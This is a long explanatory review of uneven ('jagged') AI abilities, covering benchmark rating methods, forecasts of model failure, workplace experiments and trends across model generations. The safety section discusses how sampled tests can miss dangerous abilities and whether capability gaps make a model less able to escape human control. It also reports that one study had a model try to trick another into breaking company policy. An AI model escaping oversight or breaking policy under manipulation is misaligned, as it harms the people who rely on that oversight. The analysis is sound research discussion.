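None of these methods can reliably predict a single answer. To do that, a forecaster has to know what the question requires and whether the model is good at it. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A model has an ability of 6 in reasoning and 2 in vision, and its chance of success on a task is

*P* = logistic(6 − *r*) × logistic(2 − *v*),

where *r* and *v* are the levels of reasoning and vision that the task demands, and logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. Because the two parts are multiplied together, excellent reasoning can't make up for poor vision. If a task demands 4 in reasoning and 1 in vision, the chance of success is 0.88 × 0.73, or 64%. If it demands 4 in both, the chance is 0.88 × 0.12, or 10%.

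The table compares this model with one that has an ability of 4 in both.

| Reasoning demand | Vision demand | Uneven model (6 and 2) | Even model (4 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 64% | 48% |
| 1 | 4 | 12% | 48% |
| 4 | 4 | 10% | 25% |

The two models have the same average ability, but the uneven one is better at the first task and worse at the other two. An overall score can't represent this, because on a single scale one model is at least as good as the other on every task.

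An overall score can still be right on average. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of the first two kinds of task, the uneven model will score 38%, and it will score about the same on any new test with the same mixture. But 38% is far too low for one kind of task and far too high for the other, so it will be badly misleading for a company that uses the model only for tasks that depend heavily on vision.

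Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe, uses 18 scales instead of two. They include logical reasoning, knowledge of various subjects, understanding other people's minds, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, with a written description and three example questions for each level. In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, someone moves it while she is away, and the reader has to say where she will look for it. The puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding minds but at level 0 for working with quantities.

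Rating thousands of questions by hand would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and then agreed on a level for each question. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the agreed levels averaged 0.86.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models on the questions. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. The version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest ones many times in the test would push that score below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change the ability value either, whereas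 values in the Epoch index can shift slightly as new results are added.

The ratings can also show when two tests with the same label differ in what they require. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one. A model with even abilities would show the same gap, though someone who saw only the label "reasoning" might mistake it for jaggedness.

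### How well the ratings predict

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each model to predict whether it would answer a given question correctly. Each program used the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer would be to guess, and learnt from the model's past results which combinations tended to lead to failure. The team compared this method with two that used the text of the question, one based on a fine-tuned Llama model and the other on a numerical summary of the words. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the 15 models, with more weight for the stronger ones.

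| Basis of the forecast | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| Llama model reading the question | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings were no better than those of a language model that read the question, though they took seconds of computing instead of hundreds of hours. Their advantage was small on unfamiliar tasks and much larger on entirely unfamiliar benchmarks, where they still had an AUROC of 0.75 and the other two programs did far worse. The ratings-based predictions were well calibrated, with average errors of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unfamiliar benchmarks.

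These are good results for such a difficult problem, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about any one answer. With an AUROC of 0.75, if we pick one success and one failure at random, the forecast rates the failure as more likely to succeed about a quarter of the time.

Microsoft makes the method sound more accurate than the 2025 paper does, claiming about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the paper is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which fell to 0.85 on unfamiliar ones. AUROC is also a different measure from accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

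One of the 18 scales, volume, rates how long a question would take a competent person. The ADeLe Team describe it as very predictive, but argue that METR's measure and the Epoch index are both limited by having only one dimension. They are promoting their own method, but the invented example shows that their argument is sound in principle. Human time seems to have predicted performance better in their data than in Mertens and colleagues' study, perhaps because benchmark questions have answer keys, while scores for workplace answers depend on a rater's opinion.

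Zhou and colleagues got comparable accuracy with only six of the scales, so accurate forecasts don't show that models have exactly these 18 abilities. The ADeLe Team say the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers check which ones predict results.

### Where the ratings fail

The method worked least well for models trained to reason. When Zhou and colleagues moved from familiar questions to unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by at most 0.06 for the others. The researchers attribute the larger drop to a shortage of very hard questions. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the collection correctly and often succeeded even at level 5, so the program had few examples of what made o1 fail.

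That problem will be worse with current models. The study's 15 models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful ones have appeared since. The scales have no upper limit, so researchers can add harder questions without changing the old ratings. But they would have to test the new models on those questions before relying on the forecasts. The first version also covers only text, so it can't predict whether a model will misread a clock in a picture.

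Ratings of this kind are also unlikely to capture differences between similar tasks. GPT-4o would probably rate the car-wash question and its gift-card version almost identically, because both require the same everyday knowledge and little reasoning. The forecasts would be almost identical too, although many models get one right and the other wrong. GPT-4o might also overlook the hidden requirement when it rates the car-wash question, just as other models do when they answer it.

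To predict such failures, researchers would have to rate features that affect models but that people barely notice. The car-wash experiments suggest one such feature could be how strongly a detail, such as a short distance, points towards the wrong answer. Li and colleagues could measure this only by changing the distance and asking the models again, so a forecaster would need a way to estimate it from the question alone.

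## What goes wrong when people cannot tell where a model is weak?

Forecasts based on ratings of each question, as in ADeLe, are still a research tool. When deciding whether to give a model a task, most people judge from what they have already seen it do. They rely on wrong answers if they overestimate the model, and do work it could have done if they underestimate it.

### From one answer to the next

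In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) surveyed people online to find out how they make these forecasts. Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements.

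When the two questions were paired at random, people usually left their estimate unchanged, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and asked about those more often. BERT predicted whether people would revise an estimate with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a forecast based only on whether the first answer was right. People's revisions therefore follow a pattern. If a model fails a chemistry question, people are likely to change their estimate of how it will do on a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom probably won't affect what they think of its arithmetic.

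Inferences like these work well when applied to people but can fail badly when applied to models. Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, worked out a figure about household spending but got a sum with small whole numbers wrong. It kept track of Claire's position as football players swapped places, but not of Alice's in an almost identical question. It answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but couldn't identify which act was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games as a punishment. In each case, participants who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

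A stronger model can therefore give worse results than a weaker one. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who tries the first model may use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. Someone who sees the second model do advanced calculus may assume that it can do all mathematics, and will then get wrong answers to every single-variable problem. In symbols, the share of right answers a user gets is

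Σ *h*(*x*) *t*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is the share of the user's questions that are question *x*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A new ability raises *t* for some questions, but it can also change *h* by encouraging people to ask questions that the model can't answer.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with the answers of eight models. If *b* is the probability people assign to a model being right, the model scores *b* for a right answer and *α*(1 − *b*) for a wrong one, and they scale the total so that the maximum is 1. The weight *α* reflects how serious mistakes are. A weight of 1 suits someone who would use a model that was at least 50% likely to be right, and a weight of 99 suits someone who would require 99%. The table shows four of the models.

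| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion weights | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

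The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the reversal suggests. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers count for so much that the score is roughly one minus people's average confidence that those answers are right. On this basis, people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about 61%. This small difference comes from 500 pairs of questions, and the confidence figures are BERT's estimates of what people would think.

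GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold may not mean much either, since it could come just from GPT-4 being right more often. If people gave every answer a 62% chance of being right, whichever model it came from, a model that got 79% of the questions right would score 0.569. The scores fit the simpler conclusion that people were about equally overconfident in the wrong answers of all eight models. These models are also old, and people may have become better at judging models since.

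People become more cautious when they notice mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI tool for drawing diagrams and deliberately made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Mistakes in a business analysis may be harder to spot than mistakes in a diagram, because a wrong analysis can still look sound.

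### An experiment with consultants

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when professionals use a model on work where it makes mistakes of this kind. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, is the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 report that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier". The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Senior staff at the firm designed the tasks to resemble the consultants' ordinary work.

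About half the consultants developed a new product through 18 smaller tasks that involved creativity, analysis, writing and persuasion. The others worked on a brand strategy case that required combining spreadsheet figures with interview notes. The researchers chose this case because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

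| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product tasks: average quality rating | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: average rating for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the product tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, finished about 25% faster and received quality ratings about 32% higher. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants who ranked in the lower half on their first task improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the upper half.

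GPT-4 made the consultants less accurate on the brand case. About 65% of those with GPT-4 reached the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report this loss as 19%, meaning percentage points. According to Harvard Business School, GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to follow its analysis to the wrong conclusion.

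Their answers also looked better, and the group with the lowest accuracy had the highest ratings for coherence. A manager who judged the reports by how well they read would therefore have preferred the less reliable ones. The introduction to prompting didn't prevent the mistake. It may have made people trust GPT-4 more, but the difference in accuracy of about 11 points between the two groups with GPT-4 could also be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.08).

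The experiment can't show how often such losses happen at work, because the researchers used only one case and deliberately chose one that GPT-4 would get wrong. It also didn't test whether consultants could tell which tasks to give GPT-4 and which to do themselves, since each person worked on only one kind of task and the researchers decided who could use GPT-4.

The figures are also specific to GPT-4 in 2023, when it was the most capable model available. A current model might well use the clue in the interviews, and the same experiment would then show a gain on both kinds of task. To test whether professionals still adopt a model's mistakes, researchers would need a new case for which today's models give convincing but wrong answers.

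### Why an average can mislead a buyer

A company that chooses a model by its average benchmark score is also forecasting how well the model will do the company's own work, but the average may come from tasks the company rarely has. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans gives one explanation of how this leads to disappointment. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model can do correctly, and the planks between them are tasks for which it has to work out an answer from neighbouring tasks. Just as long planks sag more than short ones, the model's answers are less reliable in the middle of a wide gap in its knowledge.

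Suppose the planks are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average plank is 5 metres long. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the way on short planks and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the plank underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In general,

average gap that a user meets = average gap × (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Here CV is 3/5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. If the pylons stand at random places, CV is 1 and the gap a user meets is twice the average. In Gans's model the average squared error within a gap is proportional to its length. A benchmark that tests every gap equally often would then show only half the error that users meet.

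This result assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge, but real tasks may cluster where models are strong. McCoy and colleagues found that models do better at tasks common in their training text, and people probably ask for common tasks more often than rare ones. A benchmark of unusual, difficult questions could therefore make a model look worse than it is in everyday use.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a retitled version of the paper, states the condition more generally. An organisation loses more to errors than the benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it gives the model most often are the ones the model performs worst on. The invented example below has three tasks.

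| Task | Model's error rate | Share of the benchmark | Share of the firm's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 2% | one third | 10% |
| Drafting letters | 5% | one third | 20% |
| Checking contracts | 30% | one third | 70% |
| **Average error** | | **12.3%** | **22.2%** |

The firm's error rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.2%, almost twice the benchmark's average. A firm with the opposite mix, 70% summaries and 10% contracts, would have an error rate of 5.4% with the same model.

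This difference can determine whether the model is worth using. Suppose each task the firm gives the model saves $10 of work and each error costs $50. Based on the benchmark's average, the firm would expect to gain $3.83 per task, but it would actually lose $1.10. If it knew not to use the model for the contracts, it would gain an average of $2.40 per task across its whole workload.

Gans uses the same kind of comparison to work out when checking a model's reliability is worth the cost. In the example, the firm gains $2.40 per task if it uses the model selectively and loses $1.10 per task if it uses the model for everything, a difference of $3.50. A check that shows in advance where the model is unreliable is better than using the model for everything if it costs less than $3.50 per task, and better than not using the model at all if it costs less than $2.40. The firm needs to find the model's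 weak spot only once, because it is a recognisable kind of work. If the model did well on some contracts and badly on others that looked alike, someone would have to check each contract.

People inside a firm may still use a model in the wrong places. In Gans's economic model, employees use AI too much when it saves them effort and the firm bears the cost of the errors. People may also use a model too little if they only use it where they already trust it, because they may not discover that a newer version has become good at other tasks.

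### What a safety test can miss

According to Morris and colleagues, the leading companies' safety frameworks focus on detecting strong abilities in dangerous fields, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Testers can try only a sample of the tasks in each field. If a model's performance varies sharply between similar tasks, its failure on a tested task is weak evidence that it would also fail at a slightly different one.

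Suppose a model can do 5% of the variants of some dangerous task, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A tester who tries one variant at random has a 95% chance of missing the ability. With 20 random variants the chance falls to 36%, and with 60 it falls to 5%. Repeated tries at a single task matter for the same reason. If a model succeeds on 2% of its tries, there is an 82% chance that ten tries will all fail, but someone trying to misuse the model who makes a hundred tries has an 87% chance of at least one success.

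A weak harness can hide an ability too, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Testers therefore have to give a model tools at least as good as those its users will have.

A test can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. The model may have memorised published questions about a procedure, or be able to describe the procedure but not carry it out. Morris and colleagues point out that complex attacks require several abilities together, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. If a plan needs four abilities and a model is excellent at three but almost always fails at the fourth, it will usually fail at the plan, so high scores on separate tests of the first three would overstate what it could do by itself.

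### Are uneven models safer?

Morris and colleagues give reasons why unevenness could make AI more dangerous and reasons why it could make AI safer. They call the danger the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A model could be far better than people at coding or science but lack the common sense to use those abilities safely. It might pursue a narrow goal exactly as stated without anticipating the consequences. In the car-wash question, a model that advises walking makes a harmless mistake of this kind, because walking is an efficient way to get there but leaves the car behind.

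On the other hand, a model with serious gaps may be unable to carry out a long plan alone. If it needs people to do the steps it can't, they have a chance to notice what it is doing and stop it. Morris and colleagues suggest that such a model is less likely to escape human control than one that is competent at everything.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different risks. Gaps in common sense make accidents more likely when people use a model. It is harder for a model to act without people if it has gaps in planning or memory. Neither kind of gap gives much protection against deliberate misuse, because a skilled attacker can do the steps the model can't and use it only for the ones it does well.

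A weakness that makes a model safer can also disappear without any change to the model. For example, a harness with better memory let GPT-6 Astra solve almost all of the ARC-AGI-3 games. If a company argues that a model is safe because it can't remember what it did earlier, somebody has to check whether an external memory would remove that limit.

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking a model's weakest abilities as well as its strongest. They expect that improving the weakest abilities would make dangerous strengths more likely to emerge and help a model combine its skills in a complex plan. But a model doesn't need to be good at everything to have large effects. They note that much of AI research is engineering, so a model strong at coding could speed up the field even if it had few good research ideas.

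Two models can have the same jaggedness index even if one is very persuasive but often wrong about facts, and the other is good at cyberattacks and easy to trick into ignoring its safety rules. Testers therefore need to know which abilities are strong and which are weak. These are all arguments about what could happen, and Morris and colleagues call for research on how measures of jaggedness relate to actual risks.

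### Testing a model on one's own work

The most direct remedy is to test a model on the work it will do. Fortune (2025) advises companies to use real customer questions and documents, or realistic invented ones if the real ones are scarce or confidential. Its example is Salesforce, which built its own benchmark for the customer-management work its software supports. The article does not report how much the testing helped.

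There is better evidence that a model's general average is a poor guide to how well it does a particular kind of work. In the workplace study by Mertens and colleagues, models did much worse on legal tasks than on most other work, so a law firm that relied on the average for all occupations would have expected too much of them.

A small test is enough to find a large weakness. If the firm in the invented example tried 50 cases of each task, it would expect one error in the summaries, two or three in the letters and 15 in the contracts. Rare errors are much harder to rule out. A model that makes no mistakes in 100 cases could still have a true error rate as high as 3%. The test should therefore be largest where a mistake would do the most harm.

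Developers can make this easier by publishing separate scores for each kind of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* recommends that an organisation multiply each score by that task's share of its work and add up the results, as in the calculation for the firm above. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects, so a hospital could give the medical subjects more weight. The paper also recommends reporting the worst categories alongside the average, because a few very bad results may matter more to a user than the mean. Reweighting can't reveal differences within a category, so a firm still needs to test the model on variants of its most important tasks.

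### Combining models with different strengths

If two models are weak in different places, using both can be better than choosing one. Suppose the first makes errors in 2% of contracts and 30% of letters, and the second has the opposite error rates. With equal numbers of contracts and letters, either model alone has an error rate of 16%. Sending each task to the better model reduces this to 2%. But the firm needs the same kind of testing to find out which model is better at which task.

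In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models to propose ideas for 155 scientific problems with no single right answer, such as finding new ways to deliver gene-editing tools into particular cells. Each model continued until an idea was too similar to an earlier one or didn't make sense, and its score was the number of valid ideas. The models had different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but less well in nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in neuroscience and was weaker in fundamental physics. Groups of models that pooled their knowledge and built on each other's ideas scored higher than any single model.

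Some of that gain may come from extra computation rather than different strengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 18 ideas per question without extended reasoning and between 31 and 35 with it, so extra computation alone can nearly double the score. One of the combined systems was also designed to use extra computation. Researchers could isolate the value of different strengths by comparing a mixed group with the same number of copies of the best model and giving both the same amount of computation. The score counts distinct, coherent ideas, as judged largely by another language model, and doesn't show whether any would work in a laboratory.

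When a question has a right answer, a user can ask two models and check the answer if they disagree. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions. They will disagree on at least 18%, and checking those will catch at least 90% of either model's errors. But models often make the same errors. All four assistants in the original car-wash post gave the same wrong advice, so comparing them would have made a user more confident in it.

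### Can a model warn its user?

Morris and colleagues suggest that a model could alert users to its weaknesses by refusing tasks it does badly, recommending a different model, or adding a warning to its answer. They also propose showing users a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and giving new users examples of both. They accept that this information might confuse people, and they don't test any of these proposals.

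A developer can use test results to warn users about a whole field, but a warning about a particular answer requires the model to predict its own success. There are signs that this can fail. Bhatia's tiny puzzle-solving model was confident in its wrong moves, and other models couldn't predict which wording of a prompt would work best for them. Neither result shows how well a current assistant can judge its own answers.

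Developers could measure how well a model predicts its own failures by asking for its chance of success before each task and comparing those estimates with the results. The estimates would have to be well calibrated and also lower for the tasks the model goes on to fail, including those that look like tasks it can do. This will be hardest when the model has overlooked part of the problem. For example, an assistant that recommends walking to the car wash because it missed that the car has to be there may have no reason to doubt its answer.

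## Is the unevenness shrinking in newer models?

Users would need such tests and warnings less if newer models were becoming more even. People who think this is happening may mean that models' weakest abilities are improving, that the gap between their strongest and weakest abilities is narrowing, or that their failures are becoming easier to predict.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. If a model's scores on two tests rise from 60 and 20 to 90 and 40, its weaker score has doubled, but the spread has grown from 40 points to 50. Failures can also be easy to predict even when the spread is wide. A pocket calculator, for example, is very good at arithmetic and can't do other tasks, so its users know where it will fail.

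### Old weaknesses in new models

Abstract puzzles used to be one of models' clearest weaknesses. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), a researcher's survey of recent progress, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on the first version of ARC-AGI and that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached nearly 100% by March 2026. The survey also describes rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.1 had scored 17.6%. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's scores in the standard harness rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

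Common sense has improved too. SimpleBench tests it with questions such as how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. Strong high-school students score about 75%. OpenAI's o1 scored about half that, although it could do graduate-level mathematics. Within about a year and a half, the best models had roughly caught up with the students. The survey also tested models in a customer-service simulation, where one model tried to trick another into breaking company policy. Older models were easy to trick, but the four newest never broke the policy. Human customers might try tricks that the test didn't include.

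Anthropic claims progress in controlling robots, the kind of skill that Moravec thought was hardest for computers. According to the company's announcement, quoted in the review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, its November 2026 model, Claude Fable 5.2, did better than other leading models and most systems built specifically for robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. This is the developer's own account, and beating other AI systems in a simulation is a much lower standard than matching a person.

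More independent evidence comes from business education. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same 615 questions from business-school cases and had another model mark the answers against the instructors' solutions. OpenAI's models improved by about 23 percentage points over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, and not only on calculations. The cases are less likely to have been in the training data because publishers license them.

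Retests of famous failures are less informative. In Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*, the interviewer mentions that OpenAI had recently been able to say ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry". Once a question is that well known, a developer may have trained the model on it, so a right answer doesn't show that the model can count letters in other words. New variants are a better test. On Li and colleagues' paired everyday questions, GPT-5.4 got only 47% right when an object had to be present, as the car does in the car wash question.

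Some weaknesses have persisted. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 found specific items in short texts 97.3% of the time, but only 36.6% of the time in texts of about half a million to a million tokens. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* retells a user's story that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out how to play tic-tac-toe on his online whiteboard but lost the game.

Some weaknesses may disappear suddenly because developers prioritize fixing them. In One Useful Thing, Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single weak part that holds back a whole system. Models used to make presentations by writing code because they could not draw text and diagrams well enough. When Google's image generation improved in late 2025, its software could draw each slide as a picture. After a developer fixes a weakness like this, users' past experience of the model becomes a poor guide to what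 it can do.

### An intelligence test made for people

Strong abilities have improved along with weak ones, so improvement in the weak ones doesn't show that the spread is narrowing. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) measured both strong and weak abilities in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. They first turned the questions of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard test for people, into prompts for six models, most of them from 2024. Trained clinical psychologists scored the answers. On each part of the test, people's scores average 100, with a standard deviation of 15.

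| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Most of the models scored higher than 98% of people in the first two columns and lower than 99% of people in the third. All six did extremely badly at spotting what was missing from a picture. Scores also varied widely within a single column. Gemini 1.5 Flash was in the top 0.1% for general information but at the 9th percentile for vocabulary.

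All three parts of this test have human norms, so the models' scores can be compared with those of individual people, which isn't possible with the ten-domain test or ClockBench. Every model's verbal score was at least 64 points above its perceptual score. If the two abilities correlate at 0.5 in people, the gap between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 points, and about one person in 50,000 would have a gap of at least 64 points. By this measure, the models of 2024 were far more uneven than almost any person.

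The working memory scores may be misleading. A person hears a list of digits once and has to remember it, whereas a model still has the list in its prompt. The low perceptual scores are also ambiguous, because a model might misperceive a picture or reason badly about it.

### The same equations in words and in pictures

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues could not use the human test to track progress, since many scores were already at the top or bottom of the scale. They wrote nine new tests with 428 questions in all, some of them far too hard for people. The memory tests, for example, use lists of up to 1,600 items.

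Two of the tests use the same kind of equations, shown as balanced scales, but one describes the scales in words and the other shows them in a picture. In an easy question, three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses, and the model has to choose what would balance one yellow triangle (one purple cross). A model that solves the word version but not the picture version can do the algebra but can't get the information from the image. The table lists six Google models in order of release, with the percentage of the 39 questions in each test that they answered correctly.

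| Gemini model | Equations in words | Equations in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46.2 | 30.8 |
| 1.5 Pro | 61.5 | 28.2 |
| 2.5 Flash | 87.2 | 69.2 |
| 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 69.2 |
| 3.0 Flash | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 97.4 |

The gap grew from 15 points to 33 and then closed. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues still describe progress on the picture version as much slower and more constrained. This fits the models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the last two, which had almost no gap. They suggest that the models' architecture favours language, and also mention a shortage of visual training material as a possible cause. If the architecture does favour language, Google was still able to close this gap.

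The next table gives all nine tests for three of the models.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Equations in words | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Matching a list of digits | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a list of digits | 38.9 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Sorting digits | 61.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting digits and letters | 50.0 | 100 | 100 |
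| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Equations in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

The standard deviation of the nine scores fell from 19 percentage points for the first model to 8 for the last. Visual tasks are still the weakest, but even the score for spotting missing parts, which Galatzer-Levy and colleagues call "largely stagnant", rose by 26 points after Gemini 2.5 Flash.

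Much of this narrowing was unavoidable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 97% on seven of the nine tests, so those scores could barely rise further while the others caught up. The gap widened when measured as a ratio of error rates. Gemini 1.5 Flash made about 11 times as many errors at spotting missing parts as at vocabulary (46.9% against 4.3%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 38 times as many (20.4% against 0.5%). The second ratio is uncertain because 0.5% is one wrong answer out of 184, and one more would halve the ratio. Harder tests would show whether the gap between the model's strengths and weaknesses is still growing. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues accept that their tests are probably already too easy to measure the next models.

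Their statistical analysis can't show whether the unevenness is shrinking either, because it assumes that each new model improved the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on all nine tests. Under that assumption, it estimates that the odds were 52 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

They report a similar pattern in OpenAI's models from o1-mini to GPT-5.4. Two of those six models can't process images, so the visual comparison covers only the other four. The nine tests also lack human norms, so the results can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is still more uneven than a person, as its predecessors were in 2024.

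### Has the general factor become weaker?

Krakauer used correlations between tests to study the question. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, grouped the models into four periods, and calculated how much of the variation in scores a general factor explained in each period. The table covers the 22 models that had scores on all four of his main tests: MMLU, GSM8K, a set of harder mathematics problems and a coding test.

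| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that models then began to specialise, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at broad recall.

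The fall from 92% to 64% is weak evidence for this because the last group has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. With four models, an observed correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period to remove any real link between the tests, and one shuffle in 20 still produced a general factor of at least 64%. With four models, chance would produce such a result even more often.

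Saturation is a further problem, because it can lower a correlation even when the abilities remain closely linked. Suppose the real differences between models have a variance of 100 on each of two tests, random error has a variance of 4, and the two abilities go together perfectly. The correlation between the scores is

100/(100 + 4) = 0.96.

If the models improve until nearly all of them score close to full marks, the variance of the real differences between them might shrink to 1. With the same random error variance of 4, the correlation between test scores would then fall to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, even though the underlying abilities are still perfectly correlated. The best models of the last period scored near the maximum on several of Krakauer's tests.

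Krakauer found a smaller fall, based on more data, when he added GPQA to the four tests. The general factor's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He attributes this to companies developing their models in different directions. But the second period lasted 13 months and the third only six, which could explain some of the fall, because a wider range of release dates strengthens the general factor. With so few models, some of it could also be chance. Both periods came before reasoning models, so those models can't have caused this fall.

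Even a real fall would show only that different companies' models were developing different strengths, not that each model's abilities were becoming more uneven.

### More accurate but not much more consistent

Foreseeing failures requires a different kind of evidence. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They were tested on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

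They ran each task five times under the same conditions and measured consistency as the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task counts as 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It counts as 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the split is three to two.

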